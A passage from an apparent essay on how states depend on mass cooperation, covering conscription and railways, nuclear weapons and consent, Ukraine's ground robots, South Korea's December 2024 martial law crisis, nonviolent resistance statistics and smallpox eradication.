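| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Forces grew fivefold over the first three centuries, but the share of people in uniform hardly changed until the world wars. Revolutionary France had only 2.7 percent of its people under arms at its peak in 1794, and 1.7 percent a year later. In the First World War the figure passed 15 percent. Many scholars nonetheless credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army, because it introduced the idea that a whole nation should fight.

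The study then compares each power's wars before and after 1789, 1859 and 1970. The share of the population in uniform showed no clear change after 1789. It was 2.1 percentage points higher on average after 1859, then dropped by 2.0 points after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. Each extra thousand kilometres of railway track was also associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

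Onorato and colleagues find that governments expecting war tended to take control of existing railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. This suggests that railways led to larger armies, rather than that governments built railways because they wanted larger armies. They also compare the British army with the navy, which had less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231 percent and the navy by a little over 150 percent. Railways probably don't explain that whole gap, since the trench war in France would have made the army grow more than the navy anyway.

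The evidence that precision weapons reduced the need for mass armies is weaker. In theory, a country that can hit targets from far away needs fewer people near the enemy, and troops massed in one place become a target. Soviet planners worried in the late 1970s that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army westwards across Europe. But the statistical link between cruise missiles and smaller forces disappears if one leaves out the two world wars. The great powers have also fought few wars since 1970, and none against each other, so they may not have needed large armies anyway.

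Railways also changed who served. Several states had conscription long before 1859, but the better-off could usually buy a replacement or claim an exemption. Countries with longer railways were more likely to conscript all classes. The study found no clear link between cruise missiles and the end of conscription, which suggests governments ended it for other reasons.

### The end of the American draft

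The United States drafted men almost continuously from 1940 to 1973. *The Evolution of the All-Volunteer Force* (Rostker 2006) gives five reasons why it stopped. So many young men reached draft age each year that the forces needed only a fraction of them, and service no longer looked universal. Research suggested that the government could afford to pay enough volunteers. Libertarians and conservatives objected to forced service, while liberals objected that poorer men were less likely to get deferments. The Vietnam War was unpopular. The army had lost confidence in the draft as discipline among conscripts got worse.

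Richard Nixon promised to end the draft during his 1968 campaign. In 1970 a commission under Thomas Gates, a former defense secretary, unanimously recommended a volunteer force with better pay and a standby draft for emergencies. According to its report, excerpted in UNO Digital Humanities Projects' *The President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force*, most of the men then serving were already volunteers, although some had probably enlisted because they expected to be drafted anyway. Nixon signed the law in September 1971. According to RAND's *50 Years Without the Draft* (2023), the end of the draft was announced on 27 January 1973, the day the United States signed the agreement to leave Vietnam.

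Rostker's five reasons for the end of the draft do not include new weapons. Weapons may have helped to keep the army's needs low relative to the number of eligible men, but so did the size of the generation born after the Second World War. Resistance also helped to end the draft, after which people could no longer resist by refusing conscription.

Crawford Greenewalt, a member of the Gates Commission, wrote in 1969 that he was certain a force in a major conflict "could not be voluntary." But the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan with volunteers. By 2006 most Americans no longer thought the war in Iraq worth fighting, and fewer people were enlisting. However, serving soldiers reenlisted at historically high rates, and the government could offer better pay and bonuses. It had nearly 160,000 troops in the two countries, about one for every 1,900 Americans, so it could keep fighting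 without the consent of nearly everyone else.

The draft had not let Americans end an unpopular war quickly either. American combat troops fought in Vietnam for about eight years, roughly as long as the volunteers later spent in Iraq. Conscription made opposition to the war wider and more urgent, but the government kept drafting men for years after the protests began.

### Scarry's argument about nuclear weapons

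Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, thinks the decisive change came earlier, with the atomic bomb. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) sets out her reasoning.

1. War injures people on a huge scale, so a government should need broad consent to start one.
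2. The US Constitution requires consent twice. Congress has to declare war, and then the population has to fight it.
3. Soldiers can refuse, so by fighting they "ratify a war."
4. Nuclear weapons let a very small number of people kill millions without any soldiers to persuade. Scarry calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons.
5. A country with such weapons has therefore removed both its legislature and its people from the decision.

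Scarry had argued in a 1991 article, *War and the Social Contract*, that the need for soldiers gives the public a voice in war. She quotes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who asked what could force an army to obey if the army was what forced everyone else. Her examples of refusal include the New York draft riots of 1863, the French mutinies of 1917 and strikes in 1919 by British soldiers who wanted to go home rather than fight the Bolsheviks in Russia. Congress never declared war in Korea or Vietnam, she notes, but she thinks the need for soldiers still gave the public a voice in both.

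These examples show that soldiers can obstruct a war, but not that they ratify it when they obey, since they may obey out of fear of prison. The French mutineers stopped one kind of offensive but not the war, and Britain still sent a volunteer force to northern Russia in 1919. Scarry's argument is stronger if it is limited to the claim that the need for soldiers sometimes restrains leaders. A president who orders a nuclear strike needs only a few officers to obey, and they have minutes to think about it and no large group of fellow soldiers to join in refusing.

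The historian Richard Rhodes was unconvinced. In his review, reprinted in Business Standard as *Absolute power*, he points out that Congress gave away most of its war powers long ago, and that a professional army answers to the president, not the people. If he is right, abolishing nuclear weapons would not restore the consent that Scarry wants. But she also calls for bringing back the draft and impeaching any president who goes to war without a declaration.

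*Bomb Control*, another review, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the choice between democracy and the bomb too simple. It notes that negotiation and other efforts had cut the world's warheads from more than 60,000 in the late 1980s to about 10,000. Governments could also take land-based missiles off high alert. A president would then have hours or days to consult others, because submarines would survive an attack and could still retaliate.

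*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (van Buuren, 2025) separates the limits on democratic control that come from nuclear weapons themselves from those that come from strategy. Only retaliation against incoming missiles has to happen within minutes. In 1985 the United States expected to have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which would leave time for other people to take part in the decision. But nobody can reverse a launch, and the people it would kill in other countries have no vote. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons escape democratic control, but a country that owns them can still govern its other affairs democratically.

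The wars that nuclear powers have fought also limit Scarry's claim. The United States had nuclear weapons throughout the wars in Korea and Vietnam but still drafted men for both, because a bomb can't occupy a country. Nuclear weapons removed the need for mass consent only in nuclear war, which nobody has fought since 1945, and governments still had to find soldiers for other wars.

### Rights after conscription

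Scarry also connects military service with the vote. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying men the vote because of their race, after the Civil War, in which 180,000 Black soldiers had fought. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War. If governments grant rights because they need soldiers, people might lose those rights when the need passes.

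Countries that stopped conscripting soldiers have mostly not withdrawn political rights or social spending from their citizens. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the people they no longer needed as soldiers, and Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after the last call-up. Public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15 percent of national income in 1980 to about 20 percent in 2019, although much of the increase reflects ageing populations. Taxes on the rich did fall, but they also fell in Sweden, which cut its top rates sharply in 1991 while it still had conscription.

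Comparisons between countries also count against a close link between mass armies and rights. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, gave women the vote a year later and has remained a democracy with public health care. Iceland has no army. Eritrea and North Korea conscript much of their population and hold no free elections. Costa Rica and Iceland are small and rely on others for protection, so they are poor models for a great power, but they show that people can have rights in a state that doesn't need them to fight. Rights may also affect the size of armies. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies enlist a larger share of their people during wars, perhaps because people with rights are more willing to serve.

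Between about 1890 and 1908, however, Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to take the vote from most Black men despite the Fifteenth Amendment, and most of their descendants could not vote freely until 1965. Landowners still needed Black workers to grow cotton, but this did not protect the men's votes, because violence and debt made it dangerous to organize and the federal government had stopped enforcing the law.

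Elsewhere, workers and taxpayers kept a good deal of leverage after conscription ended. Rich countries still raise about half their tax revenue from income taxes and social insurance contributions, most of which come out of people's earnings. This may be why no government has seriously tried to do without the public's consent. But this leverage does not easily explain why pensioners, who do not fight and cannot strike, receive the largest share of social spending in most rich countries. They vote in large numbers, which suggests that elections protect them more directly than any threat to stop work. Younger workers may also defend pensions because they expect to need them.

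France's recent pension dispute allows a rough comparison between strikes and votes. In 2023 the government raised the pension age from 62 to 64 despite months of strikes and marches that drew more than a million people on several days. An election in 2024 left no party with a majority, and in late 2025 the government suspended the reform to win enough votes in parliament to survive. The strikes failed to stop the reform but may have influenced how people voted, so even in this case their effect is hard to separate from that of the election.

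Rights probably outlasted the need for soldiers because laws, parties and habits of voting remained in place after the armies shrank. It is less clear how long these institutions would last if citizens also lost their economic leverage, because every rich democracy that gave up conscription still needed most of its adults to work.

### Soldiers and machines in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to the largest land war in Europe since 1945. President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 in January 2025. That was close to 3 percent of the people living under his government's control, a higher share than the great powers averaged in their wars before 1900. By then both sides had enormous numbers of precision weapons, because a cheap drone with a camera and a small explosive can hit a single vehicle or person. Such weapons do not end the need for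 a mass army when both sides have them and are trying to hold ground.

Russia also still needed soldiers despite its nuclear arsenal. It called up 300,000 men in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of others left the country. The government has since recruited mainly by offering large signing bonuses, and officials reported more than 400,000 new contracts in both 2024 and 2025. Recruits have been able to demand high pay, but they have not gained more say over the war.

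Ukraine had more volunteers than it could train in early 2022, but later ran short. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million people were wanted for avoiding mobilization. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described how machines increasingly held the front line. Many Ukrainians complain that officials sell medical exemptions and that soldiers have no fixed date for going home. Levi's theory of contingent consent predicts that such unfairness will reduce compliance, though the danger at the front would discourage many people from serving under any system.

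The Ukrainian government has had to take account of this. It lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25 in 2024, but refused American requests to lower it to 18. In July 2025 thousands of people, some of them soldiers on leave, protested against a law that weakened the country's anti-corruption agencies. Parliament reversed the law nine days after passing it. The European Union, which was paying a large part of Ukraine's budget, had also objected, so the government had to satisfy it as well as the protesters.

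Ukrainians also donate money directly. Units raise funds online for drones and vehicles, and charities such as Come Back Alive buy equipment in bulk. These donations can reach a unit faster than official supplies, but they are small compared with the state's military budget. For most of the war, Ukraine has paid its soldiers mainly from its own taxes and borrowing, while foreign governments have covered much of its civilian spending and supplied weapons.

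Ground robots, mostly small remote-controlled vehicles, have begun to take over some of the most dangerous work. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives figures from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software. Robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, about 800 a day. In November a battalion commander put their share of frontline logistics in the Third Army Corps at about 80 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*. That is one officer's estimate for one corps, and other corps may use robots much less.

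Robots have taken over much less of the fighting. Farr (2026) estimates in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that supply and evacuation make up about 19 of every 20 robot tasks, even in the units that use robots most. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian robots unaccompanied by soldiers. Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands, so later attacks may do better. A July ForUA article, *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами*, reports that robots could eventually perform up to a third of the infantry's functions, which would still leave most of the infantry's work to people.

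The number of missions also overstates how many soldiers the robots have replaced. Drones have made it so dangerous to drive or walk near the front that troops spread out and dig in. As Farr notes, this increases their need for batteries, drone jammers and building materials, and makes deliveries harder. Some robot missions therefore carry supplies that a less scattered army would not have needed, or that a truck could once have delivered. Robots also need operators and mechanics, and drones need pilots, programmers and factory workers. Much of this work is safer than an infantryman's and open to people who could not serve in a trench, so it widens the pool of useful recruits but does not necessarily reduce the number of people the war requires.

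Ukraine wants more robots partly because it is short of soldiers, and Zelensky has asked manufacturers for at least 50,000 robots. Men who avoid the army make their service more valuable for now, but they also give the government a stronger reason to find ways to fight without them.

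## South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the evening of 3 December 2024 and lifted it six hours later. By then, lawmakers had voted against it, citizens and parliamentary staff had obstructed his troops, and many soldiers and officials had carried out their orders slowly or not at all. South Koreans openly refused to comply, in large numbers, whereas most Ukrainians who avoid the army do so alone and out of sight.

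Yoon, a conservative elected in 2022, was in constant conflict with the National Assembly, where opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats and were cutting his budget and trying to impeach his officials. South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and the president must lift it if a majority of all members, at least 151, vote to end it. The opposition had enough seats to do this alone, so Yoon could keep martial law in force only by stopping enough members from voting.

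### The night of 3–4 December

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 23:04 | Police have blocked every entrance to the Assembly |
| 23:25 | The army chief issues a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| About 23:45 | The first army helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 00:36 | Special forces break windows and enter the main building |
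| 00:48 | The Assembly opens an emergency session |
| About 00:50 | Commanders receive an order to break into the chamber |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law |
| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| 04:26 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and his cabinet approves this four minutes later |

Members first had to get past the police. Lee Jae Myung, the leader of the main opposition party, livestreamed himself climbing over a fence, and the Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed one too. Inside, aides and staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. About 300 soldiers got into the building, but they never reached the chamber.

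The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside" before enough members had arrived to vote (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, claimed to have told commanders to remove *yowon* (commandos), not *euiwon* (lawmakers). Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, called this false (The Korea Times, 2025).

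### What the lawmakers contributed

The 190 votes came from 172 opposition members and 18 members of Yoon's own People Power Party. The opposition had 21 more votes than it needed to pass the motion alone, but the 18 votes from Yoon's party made it harder for him to dismiss the result as partisan. The People Power Party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, had publicly opposed martial law soon after the declaration, before a large crowd had gathered.

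A president can ignore such a vote, and one did in 1952, as ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out. In 2024 the troops began to leave nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon accepted it, which suggests that their commanders took the Assembly's decision as a reason to stop.

Without the lawmakers, commanders would have had no such reason. In May 1980, soldiers sealed off the Assembly before members could meet to vote on martial law, and Chun Doo-hwan, the general behind the move, held power until 1988. Yoon was much less secure than Chun. One of the country's two main union federations called a general strike that night, so Yoon would probably have faced serious resistance within days, but martial law would probably have lasted beyond the morning.

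### What citizens and staff contributed

The Constitutional Court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because of "citizens' resistance" and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. In January 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years in prison. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Suk-yeol's 12·3 Rebellion Was a Palace Coup*, the court credited unarmed people who defended the Assembly, some politicians, and soldiers and police who resisted or complied passively. Both courts were explaining why a short and bloodless night did not excuse the people behind it, so they did not need to work out how much each group had contributed.

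Soldiers entered the National Assembly building 26 minutes before lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law. If staff and aides had not been in the corridors, the soldiers could have reached the chamber before the session opened, so the staff and aides probably made the vote possible.

The crowd outside probably numbered a few thousand, and its effect is harder to judge. People in the crowd helped members over the fences and stood in the way of army vehicles. Fewer members would have got in without them, but the motion passed with 39 more votes than it needed. The crowd may have mattered more as witnesses, because soldiers who used force would have done so in front of thousands of people with cameras.

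A few thousand people is a small mass mobilization, but soldiers and officials also had reason to think about what millions of others would do in the morning. South Koreans had shown this latent capacity to mobilize in 2016 and 2017, when huge protests preceded the removal of another president, Park Geun-hye. It is almost impossible to prove that this capacity influenced any particular officer that night.

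### What soldiers and officials contributed

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officers who delayed or declined orders. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused three requests to let the troops' helicopters through because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flights. His refusals delayed the troops by about 40 minutes. Secrecy had kept most workers on the Manhattan Project from objecting to the bomb, but here it worked against the president, because Kim knew nothing of the plan and applied the usual rules to the flights.

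Yoon also wanted troops to seize the election commission's computer servers because he suspected electoral fraud. All seven members of the legal office at the military's counterintelligence command objected. Some troops on their way to the commission dawdled at rest stops, and others went to a convenience store for instant noodles. These men did less than their orders required, but very few changed sides as the soldiers in Petrograd had in 1917.

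Later evidence makes some of the best-known refusals look less clear. Kwak barred his soldiers from carrying live ammunition, and three days later he told legislators that he had kept the troops out of the chamber because he thought the order illegal. But in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, one of his brigade commanders says that Kwak called him between 00:50 and 01:00, passed on the president's order to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, and told him to cut off the electricity if necessary. In September 2026 a court convicted Kwak and four other commanders of taking part in an insurrection. Kwak received the shortest sentence, nine years, and the longest was 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

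Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became famous for telling reinforcements bound for the Assembly not to cross Seogang Bridge. The first special counsel to investigate the crisis thought he had played a decisive part in ending it and did not charge him, but a second special counsel indicted him in August 2026. 방 (2026), in *1차 내란특검 판단 뒤집은 2차 종합특검 “홍장원 말만 믿어선 안 돼”*, reports that the second team considered the story inflated because Cho had earlier sent his men to the Assembly to remove the people inside and changed course only after the vote. His lawyers say that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and that he was deliberately passive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

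Cho gave the bridge order at about 01:00, so it can hardly have affected the vote, but it may have mattered afterwards. In Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, an officer named Oh recalls hearing Yoon tell Cho's commander to keep trying to get into the Assembly even if the motion passed, because Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times. More troops there would have made another attempt easier.

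The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, obeyed an order to send officers to block the Assembly, but ignored an order to track the phones of politicians Yoon wanted arrested and to detain them. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in December 2025 for blocking the Assembly.

If the troops had obeyed as completely as an automated force might, they would probably have cleared the chamber before the vote, since furniture and fire extinguishers cannot hold back special forces who are willing to shoot. But some of the restraint may have come from Yoon himself. The court that later convicted him found that he had tried to keep physical force to a minimum, according to Financial News' *"Insurrection Ringleader" Yoon Suk Yeol Given Life at First Trial* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Oh, who also reported hearing Yoon tell the troops to break down the doors with gunfire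 if they had to. If the court is right, the orders the soldiers refused were less violent than Oh's account suggests.

### Removal and trials

Impeaching Yoon required 200 votes, so the opposition needed at least eight members of his party. A first attempt on 7 December failed because nearly all of the party's members stayed away. A week later, the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes. Police put the crowd outside that day at about 200,000, while the organizers claimed two million. The crowd may have changed some members' minds, but so may Yoon's speech on 12 December, in which he defended martial law and promised to "fight to the end". The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025, and voters elected Lee Jae Myung president in June.

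On 19 February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The court held that his crime lay mainly in using troops to paralyse the Assembly, and that a president's legal power to declare martial law did not excuse it, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Prosecutors have asked an appeals court for the death penalty, and the court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence. On 4 December an appeals court reduced another sentence from 30 years to 23, in a case about drones that Yoon had sent over North Korea's capital. Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president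 Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

These sentences give officers a strong reason to refuse such orders in future. But the case against Cho Sung-hyun may discourage an officer who has already begun to obey from stopping, since stopping halfway did not protect Cho from prosecution.

### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

South Koreans had an elected parliament and independent courts to defend, which most people who resist a government do not. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied a much wider range of cases in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Their dataset covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. They classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as protests, strikes and boycotts.

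They counted a campaign as a success if it met two conditions:

1. It fully achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak.
2. It had a discernible effect on that outcome.

By this standard, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap mainly to the number of people taking part. Far more people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of soldiers and officials.

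The comparison may overstate how well nonviolence works. The data leave out protests that police crush before they reach 1,000 people, and people may take up arms precisely where peaceful protest has no chance. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that riots often accompanied the mostly unarmed uprisings that led to democracy, which means many successes that look peaceful were only partly so.

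Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part in its largest event. In South Korea, this "3.5% rule" would require about 1.8 million people. The police estimate for 14 December was 0.4 percent of the population, while the organizers' figure would just pass the threshold.

Later data contained two exceptions. One was a short armed revolt in Brunei in 1962, which British troops put down. The other was Bahrain's 2011 uprising, in which more than 6 percent of the population took part. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had filled its security forces with Sunnis, many of them foreigners, who had few ties to the mostly Shia protesters. The security forces stayed loyal, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the government.

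Chenoweth calls the figure a rule of thumb. Very few campaigns have reached it, and most successful nonviolent campaigns won with fewer people. Large crowds may also be partly a result of success, because people are more willing to join a campaign that seems about to win.

### Why fewer campaigns now succeed

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent did between 2010 and 2019. The article offers several explanations. Campaigns have become smaller, and average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. They rely more on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a government than strikes do. People can use social media to gather a crowd before anyone has built an organization to lead it, and the police can use it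 to identify who came. More campaigns now have a violent fringe, which gives governments an excuse for repression and frightens away other supporters. Governments have also learned from one another how to divide and outlast protesters.

Violent campaigns did even worse in the 2010s, when only about 8 percent succeeded. This favours the last explanation, because mistakes peculiar to peaceful protesters would not have hurt armed rebels. Since 2019, protesters have driven out governments in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal, but failed in Belarus, Myanmar and Iran. A handful of prominent cases cannot show whether the success rate has recovered.

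### Whether crowds win without elite support

Many scholars doubt that crowds defeat governments unless part of the elite changes sides. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. In some famous uprisings, generals made the final decision. Egypt's army pushed out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 after 18 days of protest, and two years later it removed his elected successor and took power again.

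Chenoweth and Stephan agree that defections matter. In their data, campaigns were far more likely to succeed when soldiers stopped obeying, and large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to bring this about. The disagreement is therefore about whether crowds cause the elite to split, which would make numbers a source of power in themselves, or form because people can see that the elite has already split. In the second case, the crowd may get credit for a change that was under way without it. The two are hard to separate by counting campaigns, because crowds and defections usually grow together.

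South Korea's elite began to split before the crowd gathered, but the later defections came when the public was already in the streets. Han Dong-hoon opposed martial law, and Colonel Kim refused the helicopters, before a large crowd could have influenced either of them. The soldiers who held back inside the Assembly were facing staff and citizens, and the dozen or so members of Yoon's party whose votes helped impeach him cast them after eleven days of protest.

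## What decides whether a small group is enough

In South Korea, lawmakers, parliamentary staff, a crowd and some reluctant officers each helped end martial law. The table compares that night with the earlier cases. Each row covers one measure, because measures in the same crisis can need very different numbers of people.

| Measure | Required cooperators | Blockers | Could others replace the people needed? | Speed | Who bore the costs |
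|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap lines, 2008 | Ten Federal Reserve voters and the foreign central banks | Congress, which did not act | No, only the Federal Reserve creates dollars | Hours to days | Almost nobody, since borrowers repaid with interest |
| US bank rescue law, 2008 | Majorities in both houses of Congress | Voters, through members who feared for their seats | No | 18 days after Lehman failed | Taxpayers, who carried the risk |
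| Rescues of 1931 | Central banks with gold, their governments, and Britons facing cuts | The French government, British ministers, naval crews | Hardly, few countries had gold to spare | Weeks, when banks needed days | The unemployed and public employees |
| Ending CFCs | The main governments and fewer than six large chemical companies | The same governments and companies | With difficulty, since substitutes were hard to make | 13 years from theory to treaty | Producers and industrial users, then customers in small amounts |
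| British mobilization, Second World War | Millions of soldiers, workers and taxpayers | The same people, if they refused together | One by one, but not all together | Years | Nearly everyone, soldiers most |
| Ending martial law, 2024 | 151 lawmakers, and the staff who delayed the soldiers | Soldiers and police, had they obeyed fully | Staff yes, lawmakers no | Six hours | People who faced the troops |

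A small group was enough when it already controlled the deciding resource, few other people had to change what they did, and nobody who could block the measure wanted to. The Federal Reserve's committee met all three conditions in 2008. Britain's War Cabinet did not meet the first two, because it could allocate workers but not produce more of them, and nearly every household had to change how it lived.

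The other cases fall in between. In 1931 a few central banks held the gold, but the rescues also depended on the French government and on Britons accepting cuts. The chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, their customers could keep buying refrigerators, and DuPont, the strongest potential blocker, came to expect a profit.

The pattern also applies to small groups that do harm. President Yoon could declare martial law alone, but he needed soldiers to enforce it, and that dependence protected everyone else.

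A small group can still be slow to act if its members disagree. The few governments and companies that ended the use of CFCs took 13 years to reach a treaty for this reason.

The conditions are partly circular, because it is easy to call a resource decisive once the outcome is known. A fairer test is to apply them to a case that was not used to derive them.

### Smallpox eradication as a test

Smallpox, a viral disease, killed 5 to 15 percent of people who caught its main form in West and Central Africa. In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization voted to intensify the campaign against it. An independent committee certified in December 1979 that the disease was gone, as Bhattacharya recounts in *Multifaceted contributions* (2008).

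Anyone without immunity could catch smallpox and pass it on, so eradication seemed to need almost everyone's cooperation. WHO's experts at first asked countries to vaccinate at least 80 percent of their people. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, this target worked in some countries and failed in others, probably because unvaccinated people were not spread evenly through the population. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that more than 95 percent of 23 million people had been vaccinated. The province still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people vaccinators had missed, who could have numbered more than a million. Vaccinators also reached high totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren, who were easy to find.

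A different method emerged in eastern Nigeria, partly from a lack of equipment. In December 1966 a missionary told the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues about smallpox in a village. Their vehicles had not arrived, so they borrowed transport and vaccinated only people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. By June 1967 the disease seemed to have stopped spreading in the region, according to *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign. The teams had vaccinated 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, about 6 percent.

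This is the clearest evidence that vaccinating a small part of a population could be enough. Elsewhere in West and Central Africa, teams searched for outbreaks but also continued mass vaccination. They gave 153 million smallpox vaccinations by the end of 1972 in a region of about 110 million people, so the effects of the two methods are hard to separate.

Containment could work because smallpox spread slowly, through face-to-face contact, and outbreaks tended to cluster. In one heavily infected Indian district, researchers found smallpox in no more than 1 percent of villages at any one time.

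1. Searchers went from village to village with a picture of a smallpox patient and asked whether anyone had seen such a rash.
2. Guards kept each patient at home, and the programme could supply the family with food.
3. Vaccinators treated the household, its visitors and everyone living nearby.
4. Investigators looked for the person who had infected the first patient, usually 7 to 17 days before that patient fell ill.
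5. Staff kept the village on their list until six weeks had passed without a new case.

The number of people to vaccinate under each method is roughly

mass vaccination: population × share to be covered

containment: number of outbreaks × people living around each one.

At the end of 1974, India had smallpox in 285 villages. Under the 1975 rules, a rural outbreak meant vaccinating 4,000 to 5,000 people, according to *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the WHO history. That would be at most 1.4 million people for all 285 villages, while vaccinating 80 percent of a population of 600 million would mean reaching 480 million. An urban outbreak meant 80,000 vaccinations, so the real total would have been higher, but still a tiny fraction of the country. The advantage of vaccinating only around outbreaks shrinks as they multiply. In late May 1974, India had 8,664 known outbreaks,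 and vaccinating 5,000 people around each would have meant reaching up to 43 million. Earlier vaccination campaigns had also left many Indians immune, which made each outbreak easier to stop.

### How many people the method still needed

Finding the outbreaks took an enormous workforce. The states of Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported 488 cases in the week before the first big search, in October 1973. The searchers found 9,815, partly because they asked about the previous two months. According to the WHO history, about 64,000 people worked on each search in 1973 and 117,000 in 1975. Donald Henderson, who ran WHO's smallpox unit, gave a figure of 130,000 in an interview, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, and a medical review, *Smallpox*, gives 150,000. The workforce grew while the number of cases fell, because a missed outbreak mattered more when few were left.

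Responding to each outbreak also took local labour. WHO's estimate for a typical operation in 1975 allows for eight guards, 20 vaccinators and two searches of about 500 surrounding villages. With supervisors and drivers, this adds up to nearly 1,800 days of work. Temporary workers paid five rupees a day did most of it, and the whole operation cost about $2,700.

The rest of the population had much less to do. University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* reports that by late 1974 workers were visiting all of India's 100 million households every month. That is probably an overstatement, because according to the WHO history, searchers checked only a sample of houses in each village until the end of that year, and many states held only a few searches a year. Either way, most people only had to answer a question. The programme also rewarded people for reporting new outbreaks,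 eventually paying 100 rupees, or 20 days' pay for a guard.

A single family that hid a smallpox patient in 1975 could start a new chain of outbreaks, whereas the absence of one munitions worker in 1942 had no effect. That spring, a father in Bihar hid his wife and baby son from searchers who came to the house every day. The baby fell ill with smallpox more than two weeks after he and his mother had come home.

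A few officials could also have ended the method. India's director-general of health services favoured mass vaccination, and in 1974 Bihar's health minister began moving staff out of infected areas to carry it out. The national health minister flew to Bihar and persuaded him to stop. When the Bihar minister returned to the idea in June, an Indian doctor told him that when a house caught fire in his village, people put water on that house, not on all the others. The minister agreed to wait another month. Outbreaks then fell steeply, helped at first by the rainy season, when smallpox always spread less.

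The pattern holds for smallpox. WHO and the Indian government had vaccine and money, but they needed villagers to tell them where the patients were, so a small group could not have succeeded alone. The number of people needed also depended on the method, not only the threat. Mass vaccination required hundreds of millions of people to accept a vaccine, while finding patients and vaccinating those around them required well over a hundred thousand workers, the cooperation of each patient's neighbours, and truthful answers from everyone else.

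### Whether crises centralize decisions

Counting the people at the top can mislead if others make the decisions that matter. Scholars and officials have long expected governments to centralize in a crisis. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin questioned this in a 1993 article that Boin (2008) reprints in *Crisis Management*. They point out that "centralization" covers several changes. A few executives may take over decisions, as the Federal Reserve's subcommittee did in 2008. A national government may take over from local ones. Or a leader may claim emergency powers, as Yoon tried to do.

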